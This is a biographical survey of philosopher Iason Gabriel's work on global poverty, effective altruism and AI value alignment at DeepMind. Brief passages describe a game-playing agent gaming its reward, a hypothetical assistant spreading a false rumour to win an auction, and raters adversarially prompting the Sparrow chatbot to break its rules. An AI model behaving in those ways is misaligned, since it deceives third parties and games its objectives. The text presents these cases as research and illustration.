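# Iason Gabriel: from Oxford political philosophy to ethics research at Google DeepMind

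## Oxford, the United Nations and the ethics of global poverty

Iason Gabriel is a political philosopher who leads a research team at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Much of his work there concerns value alignment, the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), he divides this task into a technical part (how to build a system that follows human values) and a normative part (which values it should follow, and whose). Before working on AI, he spent years on the question of what rich people owe to very poor ones. This question belongs to political theory, or political philosophy, the study of how people ought to arrange power, institutions and resources.

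### The thesis on affluence and poverty

In *On Affluence and Poverty*, his doctoral thesis in Politics at Oxford, Gabriel (2013) asks why people in rich countries do so little for people in extreme poverty. By the figures he used, some 1.4 billion people lived on less than $1.25 a day, while Americans gave about 7 cents of every $100 they earned to overseas aid and development. Gabriel calls this apparent moral failing the Moral Problem, but he spends more time on a less obvious problem, which he calls the Explanatory Problem.

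Gabriel uses "reason" to mean a consideration that counts in favour of an action. A person has decisive reason to act when the reasons on one side outweigh everything on the other, and sufficient reason to do either thing when neither side wins. Three claims sound plausible separately: informed and rational people do what they have decisive reason to do, many affluent people have decisive reason to give more than they do, and those same people are informed and rational. If all three were true, these people would be giving more, and they aren't. Gabriel keeps the first claim, which leaves three possible explanations: affluent people lack decisive reason to give more, they have false beliefs, or they reason badly.

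Whether they have decisive reason depends partly on whether giving works. Gabriel cites trial evidence that deworming gives a child an extra year of schooling for about $3.50, and an estimate that mosquito nets add a year of life for about $10. The charity assessor GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a child for $2,300. Gabriel concludes that an average citizen of a rich country who gave away a tenth of her income every year could save hundreds of people. But at $2,300 each, a tenth of the American income per head he quotes, $40,309, would save fewer than two people a year, or about seventy over forty years. A later footnote puts the cost of saving a life anywhere from $2,000 to $11,000, so the number could be much lower. His argument still holds, however, because it doesn't depend on saving hundreds.

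Gabriel avoids basing the duty to help the global poor on any one moral theory. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, will struggle to find a better use for the money. Kant's followers ask which rules everyone could will, and nobody who might one day need help can sensibly will a rule that everyone ignore the needs of others. People who start from human rights often hold that when a state fails its citizens, the duty to protect them passes to others who can help. All of them can accept the fairly modest principle that people should relieve serious suffering when doing so requires little sacrifice.

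Whether someone must give depends on the cost. Someone for whom giving would be a serious sacrifice does no wrong by keeping her money. If the cost is moderate, morality requires her to give, but she has good enough reasons of her own not to, so declining is wrong but not irrational. Philosophers who think that moral reasons always outweigh other reasons would deny that this combination is possible. Someone who could give at trivial cost but keeps her money goes against both morality and reason. Gabriel thinks there are a great many such people, considering what rich societies spend on luxuries, and he sets out to explain their conduct.

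Gabriel suspects that many mistaken beliefs about poverty and aid are excuses for not giving. In a British survey, 57 per cent of people agreed that corruption in poor countries makes it pointless to donate. In an American survey, the median guess was that a quarter of the federal budget went on foreign aid, when the true share was under one per cent. If such beliefs were really holding people back, they ought to welcome a correction and then donate, but in his experience they do neither. He had spent about a decade explaining to people who don't give that the $1.25 poverty line already allows for lower prices in poor countries, without success. He makes an exception for beliefs about whether aid works and about what giving would cost the giver, which he thinks do affect conduct. The support for this is rather thin. One study linked trust in aid organisations to support for more aid, but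 he notes that this is only a correlation, and part of his argument relies on imagining what people would do if they believed something else.

He also doubts that the affluent place no value on distant lives, since that would make ordinary altruism, and even friendship, hard to understand. More of the explanation lies in how people reason. Here Gabriel draws on prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size, and they give extra weight to whatever is certain. A donation is a certain loss to the donor and an uncertain gain to a stranger, usually one she will never be able to identify, so these biases all discourage giving.

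Gabriel also describes plain mistakes of inference. In what he calls futility thinking, a person sees that she can't end poverty and concludes that there is no point in helping anyone. In depletion thinking, which is subtler, she accepts that she ought to help in one case but notices that there will always be another like it. She reasons that helping every time would bankrupt her, so her first judgement must have been wrong. But the later cases aren't quite like the first. Each gift leaves her a little poorer, which makes the next one a greater sacrifice, and her duty to give ends well before she is ruined.

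Many people who don't give believe that they know they ought to but are weak-willed. Gabriel thinks they are morally weak instead, because they believe both that giving is the right thing to do and that their own interests are reason enough not to do it. Weakness of will comes and goes, and one would expect it to affect other parts of a person's life, but failure to give is nearly universal, steady over time and confined to one subject. A weak-willed person could also set up a standing order when their resolve is strong, and many don't.

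This account is plausible, but it has so many parts that it is hard to say what finding would count against it. Gabriel himself concedes that if people think reason permits them either to give or to keep the money, the account doesn't yet explain why they so consistently keep it.

### Handing the duty to the state

It may be easier to avoid these obstacles than to overcome them in every donor with each appeal for money. Gabriel proposes a "wide-scope division of labour", in which the state takes over the duty to relieve extreme poverty abroad and citizens are freer to get on with their own lives, as long as they keep supporting the arrangement. The model comes from John Rawls, the American philosopher who held that just institutions should correct unfairness in the background while individuals pursue their own ends. In the usual version, the state makes these corrections only at home. Gabriel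 thinks this may leave the foreign poor worse off, because life in a market teaches people to prize possessions and to see a gift as a loss, and no institution offsets this effect abroad.

To tackle global poverty, rich states would have to give more aid and direct it to people in serious need, rather than favouring allies and former colonies as they have tended to do. They would also have to stop doing harm, for instance through tariffs on textiles and farm goods and lax oversight of illicit money. Funding aid through taxes has advantages over relying on private donations. People don't grow attached to money that the state deducts before they receive it, and when everybody pays, nobody falls behind their neighbours by giving. A public programme is also harder to cancel than a regular donation.

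The hardest objection is about legitimacy. Rawls thought that free people reasoning in good faith will continue to hold different moral views, which he called reasonable pluralism, and that a state should exercise its power only on terms that reasonable citizens could accept. Some citizens think they owe foreigners nothing, so the state needs a justification for taxing them to help the poor abroad. Gabriel replies that perhaps nobody can really treat fellow citizens as equals while denying that other human beings count. If some people can, their view might die out in a society with just institutions. If it doesn't, he argues, a minority still shouldn't have a veto when so many lives depend on the outcome, so the state need only be neutral among views that grant moral standing to everyone. The reply depends mostly on this last step, which has the drawback of settling the disagreement by discounting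 some of the people who disagree. Gabriel's 2020 paper on AI and values also starts from this kind of moral disagreement.

Gabriel also has to show that voters would keep such a system going. His best evidence is that countries with social democratic welfare states give more aid and better aid, and he points to Norwegians' pride in theirs. But in a footnote he cites a later finding by the same political scientists, Noël and Thérien, that foreign aid is less popular in countries where people see redistribution at home as a priority. Gabriel answers that concern for foreigners grows once justice at home is secure and suffers while people are still fighting for it. That could be right, but his proposal would then depend on a good deal of domestic reform happening first.

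The thesis ends with a chapter on how to bring about the changes it argues for. Political theory, Gabriel writes, is "a practical enterprise concerned with what to do", so describing a good arrangement that no one can reach isn't enough. He gives aid organisations and campaigners an important role in influencing public opinion and, through it, governments.

### Teachers, the UN and the World Bank

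Simon Caney supervised the thesis. Gabriel credits Derek Parfit's Oxford seminars on reasons and morality with changing his whole approach to the subject, and their influence shows clearly in the thesis's frequent references to decisive and sufficient reasons. Peter Singer, the best-known philosophical advocate of giving to the distant poor, sent detailed comments on an earlier version while Gabriel was a visiting scholar at Princeton in 2012. The acknowledgments also thank Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, a movement Gabriel soon criticised.

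The rest of his career before DeepMind is harder to date. He was a fellow in politics at St John's College, Oxford, and according to the Future of Life Institute he also spent "a number of years" with the United Nations in post-conflict settings. MINT's *Iason Gabriel*, a profile on the site of a philosophy of AI research group, places him at the UN Development Programme in Lebanon and Sudan, and lists visiting posts at Harvard, Princeton, the World Bank and the University of California, Berkeley. Neither biography gives dates for the UN work or describes what he did. The postings may have come before or after the doctorate, and the thesis acknowledgments don't mention them, so it is unclear whether they led to his interest in how aid goes wrong.

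The World Bank's undated profile *Iason Gabriel* lists him as a visiting researcher at the Global Insights Initiative, part of the bank's research department, while he was still teaching politics at St John's. He studied public attitudes to poverty, moral motivation and support for the Sustainable Development Goals. The UN adopted those goals in 2015, so the profile probably dates from around then or later. This work seems to continue the thesis chapter on inaction.

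### The argument with effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Gabriel is partly sympathetic to it and has relied on GiveWell's figures himself. He raised doubts about the movement in *Response to effective altruism*, published in the Boston Review in July 2015, and discussed them at length in *Effective altruism and its critics* (Gabriel, 2017), published in the Journal of Applied Philosophy. The 2017 paper concluded that the movement deserves support but has serious faults to correct.

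Gabriel distinguishes a thin version of the doctrine from a thick one. The thin version is that people should do the most good they can and use careful evidence to find out how. The thick version is that they should also measure good by welfare, seek the largest total, and rely on cost-effectiveness estimates and randomised trials, in which researchers assign a programme to some people or villages by lot and compare them with the rest. He criticises the thick version and tests it on hypothetical cases.

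In one case, a donor can split money equally between two villages that know nothing of each other, or give it all to one and produce slightly more welfare overall. The thick doctrine favours giving it all to one village. In another, a donor must choose between a programme for literate men in towns, which lifts more people out of poverty, and one for illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside, who need help more and are harder to help. The doctrine favours the programme for the men, and if donors always reason this way, the worst-off people never get anything. A third case concerns a campaign for factory safety laws that would prevent deaths but reduce the number of jobs. Gabriel believes that most effective altruists would refuse to fund it, although workers have a right to protection from dangerous conditions.

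Gabriel's remedies are milder than his cases suggest. Effective altruists could use equality and need as tie-breakers when estimates are too rough to separate two options. That would be enough in the case of the villages, where the difference is tiny, but not in the case of the widows, where helping them means a real loss of total welfare. For cases like the second, he suggests that advisers let donors who care more about the worst-off give extra weight to benefits for them. He also wants advisers to check recommended programmes for serious harms to individuals. A convinced utilitarian can reject all of this. Gabriel replies that the utilitarian may be mistaken about morality, and that advice which holds up under several moral theories is safer than advice which depends on one.

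On method, Gabriel objects that randomised trials suit only some kinds of work. A researcher can randomise which villages receive bed nets but can't do the same with a country's trade law. By Gabriel's count, all but one of the charities that effective altruism's main assessors ranked highest dealt with neglected tropical diseases, where trials are plentiful. He suspects that effective altruists were missing political campaigns that might achieve more.

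In *Effective altruism, global poverty, and systemic change*, Gabriel and McElwee (2019) describe effective altruism's favourite poverty programmes as low-value and high-confidence. They think it quite likely that some political interventions, of medium value and medium confidence, are better bets.

At roughly $2,300 a life, $1 million spent on mosquito nets saves about 435 children. Suppose a donor instead spends the million on a campaign against rich countries' trade barriers. In his thesis, Gabriel cites an estimate that removing them would bring poor countries more than $100 billion a year. Nobody knows how much a million dollars would improve the campaign's chance of success, but suppose it adds one in ten thousand and the gains last ten years. The expected gain is then $100 million. Each $2,300 would either save one child's life or produce an expected $230,000 in extra income, roughly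 what five hundred people at the $1.25-a-day poverty line live on for a year. Some donors would choose the campaign, though much of that income would go to people above the line. If the true chance is one in a million, $2,300 spent on the campaign yields an expected $2,300 of income, and the nets are clearly the better choice. A donor can learn a lot about nets from trials, but she can't use them to find out which of those chances is right.

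A simple dislike of uncertainty doesn't explain why effective altruists prefer the nets, because they also take seriously efforts to prevent human extinction, where confidence is even lower. Gabriel and McElwee therefore attribute the pattern to a preference for political neutrality, which they find understandable but misguided. Another possible explanation, less favorable to their argument, is that effective altruists are merely pessimistic about campaigns. Extinction is bad enough to justify efforts that are very unlikely to succeed, and tariffs aren't, so such a pessimist could arrive at the same pattern without any aversion to politics.

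In the most direct published reply, *Effective altruism*, Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017) reject the picture of the movement as utilitarianism applied to health and poverty programmes supported by trials. They argue that its ethics, causes and methods are much broader. This is a good answer to a critic of the whole movement. It is a weaker answer to Gabriel's narrower claim that the thick view explains many of the movement's judgements, since he had said that not everyone in the movement holds every part of that view. It has little bearing on the 2019 chapter, which assumes that the movement's causes are broad and is about why politics gets so little of the attention paid to poverty.

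A stronger defence is that if a campaign does more good per dollar than nets, effective altruists should already fund it by their own principles, and Gabriel is suggesting where to look. The movement's own answer was similar. Effective Altruism (2016) presented proven health treatments as a baseline for judging more speculative work. On the charge of neglecting justice, Berkey (2016), in *Effective Altruism, Global Justice, and Individual Obligations*, pointed out that on most accounts of global justice the very poor are victims of an unjust disadvantage. Remedying it takes resources that the well-off now hold, so giving is at least one proper response to injustice.

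Some effective altruists countered their critics by suggesting that talk of systemic change is vague and mostly helps comfortable people feel better about keeping their money. Syme (2019) defends the critics against both charges in *Charity vs. revolution*. The charge about motives is close to what Gabriel had said in his thesis about people who cite corruption as their reason for not giving. It doesn't apply to critics who give the money to a campaign instead.

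## Joining DeepMind and the argument about whose values AI should follow

Gabriel probably joined DeepMind in August 2017, the date given in an unsigned career profile on the networking site Mesh. Other accounts put his arrival at about 2018. The Mesh profile also lists him as a senior research scientist from October 2018. That would be a quick promotion for someone who had arrived the same year, so 2017 seems more likely, though both dates come from the same unsigned page.

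### The ethics unit

On 3 October 2017 DeepMind announced a research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society. Its leaders, Legassick and Harding (2017), wrote in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* that it aimed to help engineers apply ethics in their own work and help the public foresee and steer the effects of AI. Verity Harding had advised Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, and Sean Legassick had advised DeepMind on policy. According to AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017), the company had spent 18 months preparing the unit and expected it to have about 25 people within a year. It started with eight, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). The headline refers to a project with Britain's National Health Service that had broken the rules on handling patient records. The founders'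 announcement doesn't mention the project.

Six outside fellows advised the unit. The New York Post's *Google creates ethics team to stop our future robot overlords* (2017) lists them as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (whom it misidentifies as a physicist), the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, the computer scientist Edward Felten, the climate expert Christiana Figueres, and James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey. Gabriel thanks four of the six, as well as Legassick, in his 2020 paper on alignment.

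The announcement doesn't name Gabriel, and it isn't clear whether he was one of the first eight. But according to IBTimes UK, the unit's questions included AI morality and values, which became his main subject. He was writing about algorithms by March 2018, when the economist Brad DeLong quoted his essay "The case for fairer algorithms". In the extracts DeLong (2018) chose for *Should-Read*, Gabriel points out that hiding race or gender from a model doesn't remove discrimination, because the remaining data often act as a proxy for them. He concludes that technologists are responsible for the bias in what they build.

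In 2020, Gabriel and Qin gave a lecture for University College London, *Responsible Innovation & Artificial Intelligence*, which offered researchers five questions to ask about a technology. Does it have socially beneficial uses? Might it cause harm? Can anyone reduce or remove those risks? Does it still cross a moral "red line", for instance on consent, weapons or surveillance? Do the benefits outweigh the remaining risks? Because the red line comes before the weighing of benefits, even a large benefit can't justify crossing it.

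In September 2020 the Future of Life Institute introduced Gabriel as a senior research scientist in DeepMind's "Ethics Research Team", the earliest known dated use of that name. It may have been a new name for Ethics & Society or for a group within it.

### Why the method of training matters

By then he had written his best-known paper on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). It starts from the division between the technical and normative halves of the alignment problem. Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that the halves are separate and engineers could solve the technical one first, then load in whatever values people later settled on.

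His main evidence is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can over time. Act utilitarianism has the same structure, since it holds that the right action is the one that produces the most total expected happiness. Gabriel therefore expects such agents to be easier to align with consequentialist theories than with others.

Rights fit less well with training that maximizes reward. If a lie would earn an agent 10 points and its designers attach a penalty of 50 to lying, the agent tells the truth, but it would lie for 60. The penalty only makes lying less rewarding, whereas a right is supposed to rule some things out whatever the gain. Designers could instead make honesty a constraint on the search for reward. Gabriel thinks this is perhaps the most promising approach, but designers would have to specify the constraints fully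 in advance, and agents trained this way tend to respect them only approximately.

His interviewer, Lucas Perry, suggested that an agent trained to maximise happiness might adopt rights and virtues because they help produce happiness. Gabriel wasn't sure that anyone would reach a morality of rights from that starting point. He thinks some things, such as human dignity, have to matter in themselves.

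Gabriel wrote that Kantian and contractualist theories, which test actions by the reasons for them, would need an agent that understands what a reason is, and that few systems came close. This part of the argument has dated, since language models now discuss reasons fluently. But the worry about optimisation still applies to whether training makes a model act on the reasons it can discuss.

Researchers had hoped to avoid choosing principles by having AI learn morality from people, either by imitating a good person, inferring values from large records of behaviour, or selecting the best-behaved agents in a simulated society. Gabriel replies that somebody must still decide who counts as a good person, whose behaviour goes into the data and which agent behaved best. He also argues that what people do or believe cannot settle what they ought to do, since they could all be wrong.

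### One request and six targets

Gabriel then discusses six things that an AI system might align with. Suppose Anna tells an AI assistant, "Win me the flat at Thursday's auction."

If the assistant follows her *instructions*, it bids until everyone else drops out, whatever the price. Gabriel's own examples are King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, and an agent that learned to circle endlessly for points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners without finishing the race.

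If it follows her *expressed intentions*, it understands that Anna means a price she can afford, which she has put at £250,000. Many researchers were aiming for this in 2020, and Gabriel agrees that it is worth a lot of effort. To understand what people leave unsaid, a system may need a complete model of human language, including the culture and institutions behind it. But intentions can be misinformed or malicious, so he doesn't think following them is enough for alignment.

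*Revealed preferences* are the ones that show in behaviour. Anna went ten per cent over her limit at each of her last three auctions, so the assistant now bids up to £275,000. Her record fits equally well with caring more about winning than she admits and with getting carried away and regretting it. Computer scientists call this problem degeneracy, meaning that the same behaviour could be the best choice under many different sets of goals. Past behaviour is also a poor guide to rare situations such as emergencies, and people who have had little may have learned not to want more.

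The assistant could instead do what Anna would want if she were *rational and informed*. Suppose a survey that she hasn't read shows that the roof needs £40,000 of work. Had she read it, she would pay no more than £210,000, so the assistant goes no higher. It is now following a corrected version of Anna, which somebody had to choose, rather than anything she has said or done.

Alternatively, the assistant could serve her *interests*. Buying at £210,000 and mending the roof would use all her money, so it offers no more than £190,000 to leave her some savings, although Anna knows the risk and would rather have the flat. Gabriel sees much in favour of this target, because people disagree less about the basic elements of a good life, such as health, shelter and education, than about which goals are rational. He also counts autonomy among those elements, which makes the paternalism milder but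 doesn't remove it.

Now suppose the assistant could get the flat for £180,000 by scaring off the only rival bidder with a false rumour about subsidence. Anna might be delighted even if she were fully informed, since David Hume held that reason and information are compatible with any goal, including harming others. The rumour would also be good for her finances. The target has to include what Anna owes to other people if it is to rule the rumour out.

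Gabriel then considers *values*, where the agent does what morality requires, as the individual or society defines it. In practice, he says, this means aligning AI with people's beliefs about value, so designers needn't first establish whether objective moral facts exist. Principles can also accommodate the other targets. For example, Anna could direct the assistant as she likes within limits, much as John Stuart Mill thought people should be free to act unless they harm someone else.

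But his definition leaves open who decides what is right. If Anna decides, and she thinks spreading rumours is fair at an auction, the rival bidder has no protection.

### Choosing principles fairly

Gabriel argues against answering this by finding the true moral theory and building it into the machines. He thinks it very unlikely that any existing theory is the whole truth. Even if someone found one that was, the reasonable pluralism he had discussed in his thesis would remain, and whoever built a powerful technology around the theory would be imposing it on people with reasonable grounds for rejecting it. He concludes that the problem is "political not metaphysical", a phrase he takes from Rawls, and that people need a fair way to choose principles for AI that they can each accept for their own reasons. He considers three ways of doing this.

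The first is to look for principles that people around the world already share. Human rights are the obvious candidate, because African, Islamic, Confucian and Western traditions all contain arguments for them. But the most widely accepted rights, those against being harmed, give little guidance on what an AI system should positively do, and rights to goods and services have less support. Published codes of AI ethics are another possible source. Reviewers who compared 84 of them found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed considerably on what these words meant. Companies had produced the largest share of the codes, and few came from Africa or from South and Central America.

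The second is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Since they can't favour themselves, whatever they choose is fair. Gabriel expects they would want AI to be safe and would forbid actions that benefit nobody. He is less sure they would insist on human control. They might also require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off people in the world before calling it aligned. Gabriel reached these conclusions by reasoning alone, but he later worked on experiments that put real people behind a version of the veil.

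The third is to add up people's views. This runs into a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet found in the eighteenth century. Suppose three people rank three principles for AI. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the last C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every principle loses to some other. Kenneth Arrow and his successors proved that every rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent collective one breaks some mild condition of reasonableness. Gabriel therefore prefers voting combined with public discussion to continuous calculation. A vote can also give principles legitimacy, because it means that people have actually endorsed them and not only that they ought to.

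Gabriel says that these routes can be combined, but he gives no rule for cases where they conflict, and they easily could. People behind the veil might put the world's poorest first, but voters in rich countries probably wouldn't, since his thesis found that they give little of their income to aid. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because past societies accepted serious injustices without noticing. This is most a problem for the first route, which starts from what people already agree on.

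### From one user to a whole society

Anna's case involves one person and one assistant. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) note that most technical work on alignment focuses on cases like hers, and call for serious thought about "social value alignment" as well. They place AI in a longer history of concern about technologies that lock in particular values and relationships of authority.

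Gabriel next asked what justice requires when AI helps to run a society's institutions. Political philosophy offered little help. Rawls mentions technology only three times in *A Theory of Justice*, and on one common reading of Marx, technology drives history in a way that leaves little room for moral choice. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) starts from Rawls's idea of the basic structure, the major institutions that distribute rights and opportunities. Algorithms already help to decide who gets bail, welfare, housing and loans, so they are part of how these institutions work. They can also change what they measure. For example, a low credit score raises the price of a person's loan, which makes default more likely.

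Gabriel draws several requirements from this. The people who deploy these systems must be able to justify them publicly, in terms that citizens with different moral views could accept, so a company's private goals aren't enough. The systems must respect basic liberties, which he thinks may now need to include privacy. People of similar ability should have roughly equal prospects, which may mean correcting for existing disadvantage as well as ignoring race or sex. Gabriel admits that such correction could conflict with treating each individual consistently.

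The most demanding requirement comes from Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. If the most disadvantaged claimants at a welfare office wait ten weeks for their money, Gabriel would reject a new system that cuts the average wait to one week but raises theirs to twelve, however efficient it was. A system that cuts the average to one week and theirs to nine would also fall short if the office could have had one with an average of three weeks in which the most disadvantaged wait only four.

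Rawls meant the difference principle for the basic structure as a whole, so one could object that an individual algorithm needn't satisfy it. Governments could let efficient systems produce inequality and compensate the losers afterwards. Gabriel answers that money can't make up for some losses, especially of self-respect, and that designers can sometimes prevent an inequality that nobody could repair later. This argument works for a system that humiliates people but is less convincing for one that only makes them a little poorer.

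Gabriel's 2022 argument is also in some tension with his 2020 paper, in which he wanted a fair way to choose principles among people who disagree. In 2022 he writes that where AI is part of the basic structure, its goal "is not an open question", and that the answer is Rawls's egalitarian liberalism. But many reasonable people reject the difference principle, and Rawls himself came to accept that they could reasonably do so.

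Gabriel is more cautious about AI outside the major institutions. Search engines and recommendation systems influence what people believe and want, but he finds it unclear whether principles of distributive justice apply to them directly. He still thinks technologies with such large effects need public justification. To the objection that this would crowd out private experiments, he replies that regulation protects people's freedom when it governs practices that could interfere with it. That is a good reply for technologies that are imposed on people, but it leaves open how large an effect must be before an experiment needs public justification.

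### Claims, principles and their interpretation

*A Matter of Principle* (2025), which Gabriel wrote with Geoff Keeling, a philosopher at Google, is the most developed version of the argument. Gabriel and Keeling criticise two popular answers to the alignment question: that AI should follow human intentions, and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both are incomplete where several parties are involved. If an assistant honestly wins an auction for a flat on its user's behalf, for example, the rival bidder goes without the flat, and the word "harmless" doesn't settle whether that counts as a harm. They also think both answers have the wrong kind of justification, because neither takes seriously the need to justify a system's actions to everyone it affects. They propose aligning AI with principles that come out of fair processes. On this view, an assistant could do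 exactly what its user intends and still be misaligned because it treats somebody else's claim unfairly.

Fairness between claims is hard to define. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on the 2020 paper, draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If two people need one hospital bed and one claim is twice as strong, a weighted lottery would give them chances of two in three and one in three. A rule that always favours the stronger claim would leave the other person with nothing every time. When one algorithm makes decisions across a whole society, the same people could lose everywhere under such a rule.

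Existing methods look far from meeting Gabriel's standard. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, ask why someone who disagrees with an AI system's moral decision should accept it. One good reason would be that the system is probably right, as with a surgeon's advice. Another would be that a legitimate process produced the decision, as with an election. They examine crowdsourced moral judgements, training on human ratings, and "constitutional" training, in which developers give a model written principles to follow. They conclude that none of these gives people either reason to accept the decision.

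Schuster and Kilov explain why in their discussion of crowdsourcing. By another of Condorcet's results, if three people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right independently, their majority is right about 65 per cent of the time, and larger groups do better. This makes crowdsourcing useful for labelling photographs. On a contested moral question, nobody can show that each person is more likely to be right than wrong, so a majority alone gives a dissenter no reason to defer. Taking part in a labelling exercise also doesn't amount to voting. Schuster and Kilov leave open that agreement on fair procedures could provide the political reason, so their argument is a stronger objection to current methods than to Gabriel's theory.

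*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) raises a deeper difficulty for the theory, although Razeghi is criticising principle-based alignment as a whole. General principles rarely determine what to do in a particular case. Razeghi points to findings that in a substantial portion of the preference data used to train models, the principles conflict or don't favour either answer. Something has to interpret them, and much of a deployed model's interpretation appears only in its answers. Auditors who test the model on an existing collection of texts can therefore miss failures that occur in use.

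This matters more for Gabriel than for someone who only wants AI to behave well, because he thinks the principles get their authority from a fair process. If voters endorse "be fair to everyone affected" and a model then decides whether outbidding a rival is unfair, the voters haven't endorsed that decision. Gabriel saw part of the problem in 2020, when he complained that agreement on vague words can hide real disagreement and asked for principles concrete enough to guide action. In the talk version of the 2025 paper, he promises "a fuller set of principles", sensitive to context. In the joint abstract, he and Keeling promise a "complete" set, which is much harder to believe if Razeghi is right.

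Gabriel doesn't appear to have answered Razeghi in print. The nearest thing to a reply is *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence*, a short comment by Gabriel and Franklin on resource-rational contractualism, a theory in which an agent uses shortcuts to estimate what people would agree to. They suggest that a modified version, centred on impartial deliberation, could both identify principles for AI and guide its moral thinking efficiently. A model could then fill the gaps by estimating what impartial people would accept in each case. States handle the same problem with courts, where judges give reasons and people can appeal decisions. A model that interprets its own principles would need some equivalent before the losing side had grounds to accept the result.

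## Risk surveys and experiments with machine-learning researchers

Gabriel was the sole author of his best-known AI papers, but from 2021 he also worked in groups, some of them very large. CSAuthors, a database of computer science papers, lists one paper of his for 2020 and thirteen for 2021 and 2022 combined, including his solo essay on justice. He was fourth of six authors on *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) and also co-wrote DeepMind's paper on training its language model Gopher.

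Laura Weidinger, a DeepMind researcher, is listed first and Gabriel last on both a 2021 survey of risks and a 2023 set of experiments on the veil of ignorance. By convention in this field, the first name usually belongs to whoever did most of the work and the last to a senior colleague who guided it, but the order is weak evidence of who had which idea.

### Twenty-one risks

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) describes 21 risks from language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce and respond to language. The work ran from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, ending more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), a shorter conference version, explains the method. DeepMind researchers from several disciplines held workshops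 on what had gone wrong with language models and what might go wrong next, then searched research papers, policy documents and news reports for anything they had missed. All 23 authors worked at DeepMind, which was building such models itself, and they left work with outside communities for later.

The 2021 version sorts the risks into six areas:

- Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity: models repeat the stereotypes and abuse in their training text, and work less well for some groups.
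- Information hazards: models leak private or dangerous information, or correctly infer it.
- Misinformation harms: models give false or misleading answers, including bad medical and legal advice.
- Malicious uses: people use models for disinformation, fraud, harmful code or surveillance.
- Human-computer interaction harms: users trust a humanlike system too much, or tell it too much about themselves.
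- Automation, access and environmental harms: models use a lot of energy, make some jobs worse, undercut creative work and mainly benefit people who are already well off.

The paper marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". In 2021 all four malicious uses were marked as anticipated. On misinformation, the paper argued that a model which is right 99 per cent of the time may be more dangerous than one which is right half the time, because people will come to rely on it without checking its answers.

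Some of the anticipated risks depended on how quickly models improved. The paper anticipated that coding tools might come to write "functional simple computer code" with less and less human help, and that people could use them to make malware. The makers of one early coding tool had already suggested that such tools might lower the cost of malware that changes its features to avoid detection. Models have since improved in the way the paper expected, and by more than it expected, since they now write whole programs. That improvement doesn't show how often criminals use them to make malware.

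The authors also warned that language models could take over work such as answering customers' queries, but they were cautious about the size of the effect. They cited US Bureau of Labor Statistics projections that the number of customer service employees would fall by 2029 as firms automated more of the work, while demand for translators would grow rapidly even though translation software was improving. They thought mass unemployment fairly unlikely in the short to medium term and worried more about inequality and worse jobs, such as checking a model's output for errors all day with little prospect of better pay.

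*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) argues that lists of risks such as Weidinger's taxonomy are less useful for deciding whether a particular product is safe. A false statement may be serious when a user wants political information and harmless when the user wants a short story, so the same list can't settle both cases. The criticism is fair, though Weidinger's survey left out risks that depend on specific applications by design.

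### Rules for a chatbot

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues tried to train some of these risks out of a chatbot. Their system, Sparrow, answered questions in conversation and could search the web for evidence. They gave it 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice", and drew on the 2021 survey to decide which harms the rules should cover.

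Gabriel was the 28th of 34 authors. The paper's statement of contributions lists him among six people who worked on its social and ethical side, including the choice of rules, and among twelve who did the writing. Other people designed the model, its training and the collection of human ratings.

The researchers began with Chinchilla, an existing DeepMind language model, and gave human raters two tasks. In one, raters read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several replies. In the other, each rater received a single rule, tried to get the model to break it, and then recorded whether it had. The researchers used these judgements to train reward models, programs that predict how a person would rate a reply. Some predicted which reply people would prefer, and another predicted whether a reply broke a given rule. They then used reinforcement learning to train Sparrow to give replies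 that scored well on both counts.

When raters tried to make Sparrow break a rule, it did so in 8 per cent of conversations, much less often than the versions without this training. The rate in ordinary use could be quite different, since most users aren't trying to trick the system. The 8 per cent is also an average across rules, and training did not help with those on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. One likely reason is that the researchers collected less data on these rules, to protect the raters from distressing material.

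Glaese and colleagues also compared specific rules with a general ban on harmful statements. Agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect, was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any of the specific rules and 0.37 on whether it broke the general one. This supports Gabriel's 2020 complaint that vague principles hide disagreement, although raters still disagreed considerably about the specific rules.

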